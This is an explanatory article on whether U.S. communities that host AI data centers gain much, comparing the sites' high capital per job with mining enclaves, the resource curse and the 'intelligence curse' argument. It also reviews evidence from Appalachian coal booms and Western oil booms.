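# Capital-Intensive AI and the Consent of Host Communities When Few Local Jobs Result

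## What does an AI data center bring to the place that hosts it?

A data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, that holds computers along with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Email, card payments and video streaming depend on data centers. So does artificial intelligence (AI), because companies use them to train AI models and to run those models each time someone sends a request. Companies spend billions of dollars on the largest sites but hire few people to operate them, while nearby residents live with the noise, the power lines and the demand for water. Mines and oil fields have long raised the same problem. In the United States, the AI boom has brought it to county boards and state legislatures, where people argue over whether the host community shares in the gains and whether residents ever agreed to the project.

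### What the building does, and why AI made it bigger

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, call a data center "a factory for computation". Its inputs are land, structures, power equipment, cooling, servers, network connections and a little specialized labor. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, describe data centers as extremely capital-intensive, meaning that they need a lot of spending on buildings and machines for each worker they employ.

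AI has made data centers larger because training a model, the stage in which it learns patterns from text and other data, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training a recent top model takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*. To finish in a reasonable time, a company runs hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The chips have to pass data to one another quickly, so engineers pack them tightly into cabinets called racks. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Nearly all the power an AI rack uses turns into heat, which fans alone can't remove, so liquid flows through metal plates on the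 chips and carries the heat to a water circuit that releases it outdoors.

People in the industry measure a data center by its electricity use, in megawatts. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the auditing arm of the state legislature. The study also found that a typical data center has grown from a few megawatts to more than 100. The planned site in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate building program, would draw 1,400. The record for a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency, projects that data centers worldwide will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

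AI has also changed where data centers are built. Older ones cluster near cities because banks and video services need data to arrive without delay. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in roughly 12.5 milliseconds, while the model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Developers can therefore follow cheap land and available power, which takes them to places that have never dealt with the industry. The host community, meaning the town, county or other locality where a company builds and the people who live there, is now often rural.

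Who runs the site matters a good deal. A hyperscale facility is a large data center built for a cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, to run its own work, though sometimes a third party owns the shell and leases it to that company. A colocation facility belongs to a landlord, such as Equinix or Digital Realty, who rents space, power and cooling to other firms, often twenty or more of them. A third kind, the enterprise data center that a bank or insurer keeps for itself, is shrinking as those firms move to the cloud. Hyperscale facilities, the type at issue in most AI disputes, tend to go to smaller places. Bahar and Wright find that the median county with only hyperscale facilities had 36,000 private-sector jobs before the first one arrived, compared with 366,000 in the median colocation county.

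### From land purchase to operation

A project begins with a search for land, usually out of public view. A site needs high-capacity electrical power, access to a main fiber-optic route, local rules that can permit heavy industrial use and, for campuses that cool with water, a large water supply. Few counties have all four. Bahar and Wright explain that developers weigh costs and tax incentives and negotiate with local officials only after a site meets these requirements. Many developers work through shell companies whose names don't identify the parent company (Amazon uses Vadata; Google has used Design LLC and Sharka LLC) and have local governments sign nondisclosure agreements. Residents can see the construction, but they often don't learn which company is behind it, or what type of facility it is, until the work has finished.

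The developer then needs permits. If zoning rules already allow a data center on the parcel, the developer may build "by right", meaning that staff check the plans and no elected body votes. Otherwise, the project needs a rezoning or a special permit, which officials must decide on in public. Loudoun County, the core of Virginia's data center industry, ended by-right approval in March 2025. Applications from before February 12 of that year keep the by-right process, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University. Some Virginia localities had never classed data centers as industrial, which helps explain why a third of the state's facilities are near homes.

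Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than constructing it. A hyperscale campus needs high-voltage transmission lines, typically of 345 kilovolts or more, and a county without a suitable substation first needs several years of utility planning. New lines between regions can take up to ten years, according to Brookings' *The future of data centers* (2025). Some developers avoid the wait by generating power from natural gas on site. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is starting with on-site gas and will connect to the grid as the campus grows.

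A data center employs the most people during construction. One building takes about 12 to 18 months and some 1,500 workers at the peak, including surveyors, equipment operators, steel erectors, electricians and pipefitters. A full campus can take five years or more. The biggest AI sites are built faster for their size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The 875-acre Abilene site, with a budget of $32 billion, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Fortune's *Inside today's AI data centers* (2026) cites experts who say these campuses are never really finished, since companies add phases over decades and refit old halls for new chips, so short-term jobs may come in waves. In Bahar and Wright's data, about half of the counties that got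 a first large data center later got at least one more.

Once built, a data center runs for many years with a small staff. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centers. Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, gives a range of 20 to 50 workers in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*. The staff maintain hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts and replace them as they fail.

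### Capital per job

Bahar and Wright estimate that a typical hyperscale campus costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 people in operations. That works out to $10 million per permanent job if cost and staffing are both at the low end or both at the high end. Across other combinations, the figure ranges from $2.5 million (a $500 million campus with 200 staff) to $40 million (a $2 billion campus with 50).

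Real projects provide a check on this. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Governor Stein Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $10 Billion in North Carolina* (2025) and the Mississippi Governor's Office each give totals for an Amazon data center program. The comparison projects are two car plants and two of Amazon's robotic warehouses. Mazda and Toyota share one of the plants, in Alabama, and its enlarged budget appeared in Area Development's *Mazda Toyota Manufacturing Plans $830 Million Assembly Plant Expansion* (2020). Scout Motors planned the other for South Carolina, and Fortune (2023) covered it. The warehouse figures come from the Rhode Island Governor's Office and Louisiana Economic Development's *Gov. Edwards Announces New Amazon Robotics Facility In Baton Rouge*.

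| Project | Investment | Permanent jobs | Capital per job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hyperscale campus | $0.5–2 billion | 50–200 | about $10 million | Bahar and Wright |
| Amazon data centers, North Carolina | $10 billion | at least 500 | up to $20 million | North Carolina Department of Commerce |
| Amazon data centers, Mississippi | $25 billion | over 2,000 | about $12.5 million | Mississippi Governor's Office |
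| Mazda Toyota car plant, Alabama | $2.3 billion | up to 4,000 | about $580,000 | Area Development |
| Scout Motors car plant, South Carolina | $2 billion | 4,000 | $500,000 | Fortune |
| Amazon warehouse, Rhode Island | $400 million | over 1,500 | about $270,000 | Rhode Island Governor's Office |
| Amazon warehouse, Louisiana | $200 million | over 1,000 | about $200,000 | Louisiana Economic Development |

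A data center uses nearly twenty times as much capital per permanent job as a car plant, and around forty or fifty times as much as a warehouse. These ratios are rough because most of the job counts are company promises, but no plausible error would eliminate differences this large.

For the newest AI sites, $10 million a job is probably too low. Bahar and Wright's campuses draw 100 to 500 megawatts, so their cost range works out to $4 million to $5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates about $30 million per megawatt for frontier sites, mostly for chips and other computing hardware. The sources differ less on staffing. The trade publication Latitude Media reports 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts at the most automated campuses. At those rates, a one-gigawatt AI site would cost $30 billion and employ 250 to 400 people, or $75 million to $120 million a job.

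Even without its computers, a one-gigawatt site still costs between $28 million and $44 million per operator, based on Latitude Media's figure of $11 billion. Excluding the computers is fair because companies replace servers every five to seven years, so they aren't much like the walls and presses of a car plant.

Higher pay at data centers makes up only a little of the difference. Data center workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, while the City of Huntsville expected an average of $50,000 at the Mazda Toyota plant. At those averages, a $500 million campus with 50 staff pays $5 million in wages a year, or one cent per dollar invested. The car plant, at its original budget of $1.6 billion, would pay $200 million a year, or more than twelve cents per dollar.

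### What flows in and what the site draws on

A data center brings large but temporary construction wages and a small, steady permanent payroll. In Virginia, a fully trained electrician can make about $56 an hour on construction. Some of the building workers are local, while others, as Green points out, come from other states and take their pay home with them. Economists have reached different estimates of how many further jobs result from either the construction wages or the permanent payroll.

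Purchases are the largest sum and the most likely to go outside the host community. JLARC found that construction accounts for about 20 percent of data center capital spending in Virginia, and that most of this probably stays in the state. Computing and mechanical equipment makes up 68 percent, and most of that money leaves the state because no major server manufacturer operates in Virginia. A single county presumably keeps less than the state does, because it has fewer contractors and suppliers.

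Data centers also bring in taxes, mainly on land, buildings and equipment. In five Virginia localities with fairly mature markets, they supplied from under 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. The share depends on the size of the local industry and the tax rate, which some localities have cut sharply to attract projects. At least 35 states offer the industry tax incentives as well.

A data center also draws on electricity and water that residents use. Its largest demand is for electricity. At JLARC's rate for a small town, a campus of 100 to 500 megawatts uses as much as 100,000 to 500,000 people. The effect on household bills depends on the local system's spare capacity and on who pays for new lines and power plants. Water use varies more than one would expect from the public debate. Cooling towers evaporate water, and some data centers consume as much as 500,000 gallons a day. But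 air-cooled systems reuse most of their water, and most of Virginia's data centers use no more than a large office building does.

Data centers take up large parcels of land and come with substations, fences and floodlights. The loss of quiet is harder to quantify. Most facilities draw no noise complaints, but some neighbors told JLARC that the constant low-frequency sound affects their well-being, even though it rarely breaks a noise ordinance and isn't loud enough to damage hearing. Backup diesel generators normally add little air pollution because regulators limit their use. Gas turbines that run all day can pollute more, and in Memphis nitrogen dioxide levels rose near the site where the AI company xAI had installed them.

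### Consent, and who can give it

People who argue about these projects tend to confuse four ideas. One is legal approval, which means that officials have issued every permit the law requires. Under by-right zoning, a project can have legal approval before most neighbors have heard of it.

Acceptance means that people put up with the project. They may like it, or they may have decided that a fight is hopeless. Consent requires agreement from people who were informed and could have refused. Shell companies and nondisclosure agreements are a problem for consent in particular, because nobody can meaningfully agree to a facility whose owner, size and water use are secret. If residents don't object while those facts are hidden, their silence is little evidence of what they think.

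A decision to host a data center is legitimate when the body that made it had the right to do so and used a process that the losers have reason to respect. This doesn't require everyone's consent. A county board can decide legitimately if it publishes the terms, hears objections and votes, even if it overrules some of the neighbors. A town can also consent to a data center without the decision being legitimate, as when it gladly agrees to a campus whose noise and traffic fall mainly on people across the county line, who had no vote.

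That last case shows how awkward the word "community" is, because each effect of a data center reaches a different set of people. Noise affects a few streets, property tax goes to a county or school district, and the cost of new power lines can spread over a utility's whole territory. Interests also differ within the host county. A landowner can sell a field, take the money and move away, but has no authority to consent for the neighbors. Building workers have a stake too, and a union representative in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from data centers had raised the union's apprentice intake from 300 per course to 500. But many of these workers live elsewhere and will be on another site in two years. The neighbors will remain, though those who come to a hearing may not be typical of the county, where other households might welcome the tax revenue.

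An elected county board has the best claim to speak for all residents, because they can vote it out. But that claim depends on voters knowing what the board knows, and board members who have signed a nondisclosure agreement are not free to tell voters the terms they are negotiating for them.

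## How can a large investment leave little behind?

County boards negotiate mostly over money, but a project's announced cost is a poor guide to how much money will stay in the county. Economists encountered this problem long before data centers existed, in poor countries where foreign companies had opened mines and plantations. Investment and exports grew quickly, but nearby towns often gained little. Research on enclaves explains how money can bypass a place, and research on the resource curse examines the possibility that a place can receive the money and still end up worse off.

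### Enclaves and linkages

The economist Hans Singer set out the basic argument in 1950. Opening a mine leads to activity elsewhere, as factories build the machines, banks earn interest, and managers learn skills that they use in the next venture. Economists call these knock-on gains multiplier effects. Singer argued that when a foreign company opens a mine in a poor country, most of these effects occur in the company's home country, which also receives the profits.

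An enclave economy is an industry that operates in a place but buys, hires and reinvests little there. Phelps, Atienza and Arias (2015) add in *Encore for the Enclave* that an enclave depends on one or a few large firms and specializes heavily in one activity. It can grow fast for years, but it lacks the side benefits of an ordinary industrial cluster, such as a pool of skilled workers and know-how that passes from firm to firm.

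The problem can be broken into parts using what the economist Albert Hirschman called linkages, the ties between an industry and the firms around it. In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), Hirschman described backward and forward linkages. A backward linkage runs to suppliers, as when a brewery's demand for bottles leads someone to open a glassworks. A forward linkage runs to firms that use the product. His later essay *A Dissenter's Confession* explains how he and others extended the idea to countries that export raw materials. A consumption linkage arises when workers and owners spend their new income and local producers eventually meet that demand. A fiscal linkage arises when the state taxes the income and invests the proceeds elsewhere in the economy.

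A data center has weak forward linkages, meaning it attracts few local businesses that use its output, because that output crosses the country in milliseconds. A sawmill benefits from being near the forest because logs are expensive to move, but a business next door to a data center gets no better access to AI than one a thousand miles away.

Hirschman also noticed that a country can usually have some linkages only by giving up others. Fiscal linkage was supposed to compensate for the other linkages that enclaves lack. Few local people will defend a foreign-owned mine, so a government should find it easier to tax than thousands of farmers.

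Horesh, in *Where have all the Linkages Gone?*, tested this against Ghana, which had both kinds of industry, and it did not hold. In 1960 Ghana exported 135 million New Cedis' worth of cocoa, grown by peasant farmers, and 56 million New Cedis' worth of minerals, mined mostly by foreign companies. Taxes took over 30 percent of the value of the cocoa and about 7 percent of the value of the minerals. Tax per worker was still roughly the same in both industries, about 80 New Cedis, so each mine worker must have accounted for more than four times as much export value as each cocoa worker. Tax per worker therefore makes any industry that employs few people look more heavily taxed than it is, and the same caution applies to data centers.

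Ghana's mines fit the enclave pattern in other ways. The companies imported their equipment. Profits and savings sent abroad may have exceeded a third of export earnings. One lasting linkage was the railway from the mines to the port at Sekondi, which opened the west of the country to trade.

### Antofagasta, and whether outsourcing helps

In Antofagasta, the region that produces half of Chile's mining output, Phelps and colleagues tested the expectation that enclaves dissolve once companies stop doing everything themselves.

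Mining there used to be organized around company towns. Chacabuco, a nitrate town that lasted from 1924 to 1938, had about 7,000 people, 1,700 of them in nitrate production, and a school, a church and a large theater. Workers spent their wages in town, but some companies paid in tokens that only the town's shops accepted, so the spending returned to the employer. As the nitrate industry declined from the 1930s, nearly all the company towns closed.

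Today's mines use camps, where workers stay for a run of shifts and then go home. Mining companies in Chile contract out over 60 percent of the workforce, compared with 24 percent in Australia and Canada and 8 percent in the United States. Antofagasta's small businesses mostly got routine contracts such as cleaning, transport, repairs and catering. A program to develop world-class mining suppliers drew 77 percent of its first 65 firms from Santiago and nearby cities and only 15 percent from Antofagasta. Specialist suppliers had reason to settle in Santiago, where the mining companies have their headquarters and skilled staff prefer to live. More than 10 percent of Antofagasta's labor force commutes from other regions and takes its pay home. The national government collects the mining revenue and reserves no share for the regions that produce it.

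Chile as a whole gained suppliers and tax revenue, while the mining region remained almost an enclave. The same investment can look successful nationally and disappointing locally, which helps explain why national politicians and county residents can disagree about data centers even when both have the facts right.

Chile is only one country, and a very centralized one. Addison and Roe (2024), in *Extractive industries*, grant that mines and oil fields have strong enclave features: imported machinery, profits sent abroad, few jobs and remote sites. But they argue that governments make matters worse by treating mines purely as sources of revenue. Australia, Canada and Norway built wide networks of firms around their resource industries. Even an isolated mine can share its power supply with nearby towns and businesses.

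Hirschman's essay contains another reason not to blame capital intensity alone. In an International Labour Office study of the more industrialized countries of Latin America, investment in large, capital-intensive industry created as many jobs as investment in small, labor-intensive firms when jobs at suppliers and customers were counted along with those in the factories. This depended on having the suppliers within the country. A rural county that hosts a data center seldom has such suppliers, because the makers of chips, servers and transformers are elsewhere.

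### How much of the value stays

A simple ratio puts these linkages on one scale:

R = (W + P + T + O) / V

W is wages paid to residents and T is taxes paid to local governments. O is payments to local owners, such as rent on land. P is what local suppliers keep from sales to the facility after paying for goods they bring in from outside. V is the facility's value added, the value of its output minus its purchases from other firms. Because value added excludes those purchases, R is not strictly a share, and it could in principle exceed 1 for a plant that bought nearly everything locally.

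The figures below are invented, and only the staffing and average pay behind them resemble real cases. The data center employs 100 workers at an average of $100,000, and the car plant employs 4,000 at an average of $50,000. In each case, some of the workers live outside the county.

| Invented example, in $ million a year | Data center | Car plant |
|---|---|---|
| Value added (V) | 500 | 500 |
| Wages to residents (W) | 8 | 170 |
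| Kept by local suppliers (P) | 4 | 40 |
| Local taxes (T) | 16 | 15 |
| Payments to local owners (O) | 2 | 0 |
| Total kept locally | 30 | 225 |
| R | 6% | 45% |

Suppose each county now grants a tax abatement, halving the local tax to attract the investment. The data center county loses $8 million, more than a quarter of what it was keeping. The car plant county loses $7.5 million, about 3 percent. An abatement that makes sense for a factory, because the wages are much larger than the lost tax, can give away most of what a data center offers the county.

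A deal with a low R isn't necessarily bad. In a county of 20,000 people, the invented $30 million comes to $1,500 a person each year, which many rural governments would be glad to have. R also leaves out harms such as noise or higher power bills.

The denominator is also debatable. Gross value added includes the money a company must set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and a data center wears out a lot of equipment. If $300 million of the data center's $500 million goes to replacing aging servers, R rises to 15 percent when calculated on the remaining $200 million. The company could fairly argue for using that figure.

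In practice, outsiders may be unable to calculate V. Polimetrics' *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, a newsletter essay, points out that a company can legally shrink the profit it reports at one site through internal loans, depreciation schedules and the prices its subsidiaries charge one another. The essay recommends sharing revenue instead, since revenue is easier to audit. That works for a colocation facility, which bills its tenants. But a hyperscale facility runs its owner's work and may sell nothing, so its revenue also depends on a price the company sets for itself. Local governments do better to tax things they can see, like land, buildings and machines.

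### How resource money can do harm

The resource curse is the finding that places rich in natural resources often have slower growth or worse government than other places, though its scope is disputed. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for it, which don't all require the same conditions.

The best-known explanation is Dutch disease, named for what happened in the Netherlands after a large discovery of natural gas. When a country starts exporting a resource, foreign buyers need its currency to pay for it, so the currency rises. Imports become cheaper, and the country's other exports become more expensive abroad. The resource companies, and the people who spend the new income, also bid up wages and rents. Factories and farms then face higher costs and lower-priced competition, and some close. Addison and Roe point to Nigeria, where cheap imported food undercut farmers in the first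 decades of the oil economy. The damage can outlast the boom because manufacturing is where an economy gains most from practice and new technology, as a guest contributor explains in Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*.

A large investment does not have to leave little behind. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that a resource boom must crowd out manufacturing. Addison and Roe cite research on Norway and Australia that found gains from the resource industry spread to the rest of the economy.

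A county has no currency of its own, so only the part about wages and rents can apply to it. A data center under construction can hire away a small county's electricians and fill its rental housing. Once the site opens, a staff of 50 is too small to affect local wages much. The campus may still crowd out other employers by using up the local grid's spare capacity, an effect the mining literature has little reason to discuss. A food processor that wants to expand may then have to wait years for a connection.

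Boom and bust can also hurt a place, even if no other industry shrinks. High ore prices bring workers, and local governments borrow to build roads, schools and water mains for them. When the price falls or the ore runs out, the workers leave and the remaining residents must repay the debt. Such busts left ghost towns in northern Chile.

The third mechanism works through public budgets. Hirschman observed that easily collected revenue tends to arrive before anyone has good plans for it, so governments either hoard it or waste it. In Ghana, according to Horesh, colonial governments mostly hoarded it and later governments mostly wasted it. In the nineteenth century, Peru had a windfall from guano, bird droppings that Europe bought as fertilizer, and its government abolished other taxes and raised spending as if the guano would last forever. Alaska guards against this by placing part of its oil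 royalties in a permanent fund, worth $80.5 billion in mid-2024, and paying residents a yearly dividend from the earnings.

The last mechanism concerns power. Governments that live on taxes need a productive population and some cooperation from it. A rentier state, which lives mainly on payments for a resource, needs much less of either. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Ross suggested this was partly because rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how the government spends. The rulers can also buy support, or pay for police and soldiers to rule without it.

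Resource rents alone don't determine the outcome, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had rents of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced, with those who feared revolt building welfare states and those who felt safe enriching themselves.

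### "The Intelligence Curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any human job. They start from the claim that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolt. Schools, roads and courts pay for themselves because they make citizens more productive.

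If AI systems do the work, a government's revenue comes from the companies that own the systems. Spending on schools no longer raises that revenue, so governments have less reason to spend. People who earn nothing also lose the bargaining power to object. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens could fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine say that one sign the intelligence curse has begun would be budgets in rich countries starting to look like those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

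They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to manage the oil, and soldiers and officials to keep the state running, while advanced AI and robots could replace all of them. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI does not run out.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the oil cases in *The Intelligence Curse* don't support such a general law, because Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways to credit Norway's success to good institutions alone. Drago and Laine do cite a broader comparison, by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is evidence against their forecast, at least for established democracies, but doesn't refute it, because Norway's government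 still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its workers. Every oil state so far has needed human labor, so we can't tell from these cases whether democracy would survive in a state that didn't.

Another reader thought economic incentives work too slowly to matter much compared with AI-enabled coups, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, but that propaganda is a different problem, which the series mentions only in passing.

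The rent from AI goes to the companies that own the models and the governments that can tax them, and a host county is usually neither. It is in the position of Antofagasta, a Chilean region whose copper rents go largely to mining companies and the national government, rather than that of an oil sheikhdom, which collects the rent itself.

### A mine and a data center compared

People in places with a history of mining often compare data centers to mines, and the comparison is only partly accurate. In Tucker County, West Virginia, which lost its last coal mine in 2026, a company has proposed a data center with its own power plant. "We know what resource extraction looks like," said Nikki Forrester of the opposition group Tucker United in Dollars & Sense's *The High Costs of the Cloud* (2026).

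| Feature | Mine | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| What holds it to the site | Ore, which can't move | Power, fiber, land and permits, which other counties may also have |
| Who owns the resource | A government or a private holder of mineral rights | Nobody local, apart from the sellers of land; the company owns the computers |
| Main public payment | Royalty or severance tax | Property tax, often with large exemptions |
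| How value is lost | Ore runs down over the life of the mine | Servers last five to seven years; the building lasts much longer |
| What the operator buys locally | Transport, repairs, cleaning, catering | Construction, security, maintenance, sometimes electricity |

Ownership explains the difference in public payments. A company pays a royalty to an owner for taking something away. A severance tax, which states such as Wyoming and North Dakota levy on oil, gas or coal as it leaves the ground, compensates the public for the permanent loss of a resource. A county can't claim to own the electricity in a data center or the text on which a company trains its models. Polimetrics suggests treating a data center's power and water use as a kind of extraction, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison works better for water from a shrinking aquifer than for electricity,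 since utilities can build more power plants.

Scarcity is a sounder basis for charging more. Suppose a company would lose $40 million (an invented figure) if it had to use its next-best site, because the grid connection there would take two years longer. The county could then ask for up to $40 million above ordinary taxes and still be the company's best choice. Economists call that margin a rent. Few counties have the power, fiber, land and zoning that a hyperscale campus requires, so some of them probably hold a valuable rent and give it away in tax abatements. Others have close substitutes nearby and hold almost none.

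The county's bargaining position also changes over time. Once a mining company has sunk a shaft, it can't move it, so the government can demand more. A data center company can't move its building or substation either, but most of the money at an AI site goes into computers, which the company can move or choose not to replace. The county therefore has the most bargaining power before it grants the permits, when nondisclosure agreements keep residents from knowing what the county has to bargain with.

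Fast depreciation also makes the revenue uneven. Suppose a county taxes equipment at 1 percent, and a company installs $1 billion of servers that lose value evenly over six years. The tax would bring in $10 million in the first year and under $2 million in the sixth. If the company then installs new servers, the revenue jumps back up. If it doesn't, the county has a budget crisis that nobody outside the company could have predicted, whereas a mining town can at least watch the price of copper for warning.

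Sometimes most of the tax revenue goes elsewhere. A 2025 West Virginia law sends most property tax revenue from large data centers away from the localities that host them, much as Chile's government keeps the revenue from Antofagasta's copper.

### What the comparison predicts

If data centers are economic enclaves, local employment should rise during construction and fall back afterward, and the permanent jobs should create few others nearby. The gains should be larger in big metropolitan counties than in rural ones, because cities already have the contractors and specialists that a facility hires. Hyperscale campuses tend to be built in smaller places, so they should bring smaller employment gains to their host communities than colocation facilities do.

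Tax terms should affect what a county gains more than hiring promises do. Two counties with identical campuses could collect very different amounts of tax revenue if one gives up its equipment tax and the other keeps it. Counties with a rare combination of power and land should be able to refuse an abatement and still get the project.

Crowding out should be milder than in an oil boom. After construction, it should raise land prices and lengthen the wait for electricity but have little effect on wages. The rentier effect, in which outside revenue makes officials less dependent on their voters, is harder to predict. Generous tax exemptions leave a county with too little money for this to happen. But if one company pays a large part of the budget, officials may become reluctant to regulate it, and this would show early in disputes over noise.

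The enclave view would be weaker if small counties that had few suppliers when a data center arrived saw lasting job growth outside construction. It would also be weaker if local firms moved up from cleaning and security into the specialized work, which Antofagasta's suppliers mostly failed to do.

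## What happened to places that hosted mines, oil fields and gas wells?

If data centers behave like enclaves, the places that hosted earlier capital-intensive industries should show what to expect. Economists have followed such places through several booms and busts. The earliest and best-known studies compared whole countries, and their findings have held up worst.

### Why the country comparisons lost force

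Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner started the modern dispute in 1995 with *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*. They measured each country's resource exports as a share of its national income in 1971 and found that countries with a high share grew more slowly through 1989. The pattern held after they accounted for differences in starting income, trade policy and investment.

Measuring a country's dependence on natural resources by resource exports as a share of its economy can mislead, because a high share may mean that the rest of the economy was already failing. If two countries each export $10 billion of copper, the share is 5 percent in a $200 billion economy and 50 percent in a $20 billion one (invented figures). *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, 2008) instead used estimates of the value of minerals in the ground, and found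 that richer deposits went with faster growth. That measure is also flawed, since wealthy countries have surveyed their territory more thoroughly and so know of more minerals.

The data also cover only one commodity cycle, in which prices soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s. Osmel Manzano and Roberto Rigobon argued in 2001 that the slow growth came largely from debt, because governments had borrowed against high prices and couldn't repay when prices fell. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that resources held back growth only where institutions were weak.

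The evidence therefore supports the resource curse only under some conditions, and country data are poorly suited to finding them because countries differ in too many ways at once. Regions of one country are easier to compare because they share a currency, a national government and much of their law. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Resources on Economic Outcomes* covers the American states from 1936 to 2015 and reports that resource endowments had no effect on long-run growth in income per person, though states with a lot of coal gained population more slowly. Counties and towns allow a closer look, and geology helps with the comparison because the location of a coal seam doesn't depend on the local economy.

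### Coal in Appalachia

The price of coal rose 28 percent in real terms between 1969 and 1970 because of new regulations, and another 44 percent between 1973 and 1974 because of the oil embargo. It then fell through the 1980s. *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) used this cycle to measure how mining jobs affect the rest of a local economy.

Researchers compared the 32 counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that drew at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969 with 139 counties of similar population in the same states that had no coal. From 1978 to 1982, when coal prices held steady, jobs and earnings grew at about the same rate in both groups. This makes the comparison more convincing because it suggests that the two groups would have grown at similar rates without the price shocks.

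Mining employment in the coal counties grew by 6.8 percent a year in the boom and shrank by 7.8 percent a year in the bust. Each new mining job in the boom created another 0.17 jobs in construction, shops and services, while each mining job lost in the bust eliminated another 0.35 jobs in those sectors. Economists call this ratio the local multiplier. The coal multipliers were lower than one might expect, because many of these counties were a long drive from any city where people could shop instead.

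But those multipliers come from year-to-year changes. When Black and colleagues measured changes over five years, they got 0.72 for the boom and 1.10 for the bust. Businesses such as restaurants take time to open after a mine starts hiring, so the five-year figures are probably closer to the full effect, and 0.17 is the low end of the estimates for mining. By either method, each mining job lost in the bust eliminated more local jobs than each one gained in the boom had created, partly because more people left during the bust than had arrived during the boom.

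The gains from the boom reached the people who already lived there. Non-mining wages rose 5.8 percent relative to the comparison areas between 1970 and 1980. The number of poor families fell even though the population grew, so better-off newcomers can't explain the drop. Among men aged 20 to 49 in the coal areas in 1980, 81 percent had lived in the same county five years earlier, compared with 74 percent in the areas without coal. Young men who would once have gone north to work in factories were staying home, and some who had left came back. The process reversed in the 1980s, when non-mining wages fell 9.3 percent and poverty rose.

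Residents benefited because they could do the work. Two-thirds of the region's coal miners in 1970 hadn't finished high school, and nearly any local man of working age could get a job in a mine. By contrast, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, built from 1974 to 1977, needed skilled workers, and contractors brought almost all of them from Texas and Oklahoma. The project added about 50,000 jobs each summer to an economy that had 95,000 in 1970. Workers from elsewhere still spend money locally while they are there, and William Carrington's 1996 study, which Black and colleagues compare with their own, found strong spillovers into most other sectors.

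### After the oil boom

Coal counties lost much of what they had gained, and some oil counties may have ended up worse off than they would have been without the boom. *Resource booms leave regions worse off once they fade out* (Jacobsen and Parker, 2016) compared oil-rich counties in the American West with nearby rural counties that had no oil, from 1969 to 1998. At the height of the boom, income per person in the oil counties was more than 10 percent above its earlier level. After the bust, it settled about 6 percent lower than it would have been without the boom. Unemployment payments rose right after the peak and did not return to their old level during the study period.

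Crowding out explains only a little of this. Farm profits fell during the boom, as one would expect if farmers had to match oil-field wages. Jacobsen and Parker put more weight on residents' choices during the boom. People trained for boom jobs and bought equipment for boom businesses, but the training and equipment were of little use once drilling stopped. Many people were slow to leave even as wages and profits fell.

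They do not call the boom a curse, because the good years came first and were large enough to make the total effect on the counties arguably positive. Jacobsen, Parker and Winikoff (2023), however, tracked households rather than counties from 1969 to 2012 in *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?*, so people who moved away stayed in the data. They judged the net effect on lifetime earnings to be arguably negative for people under 55.

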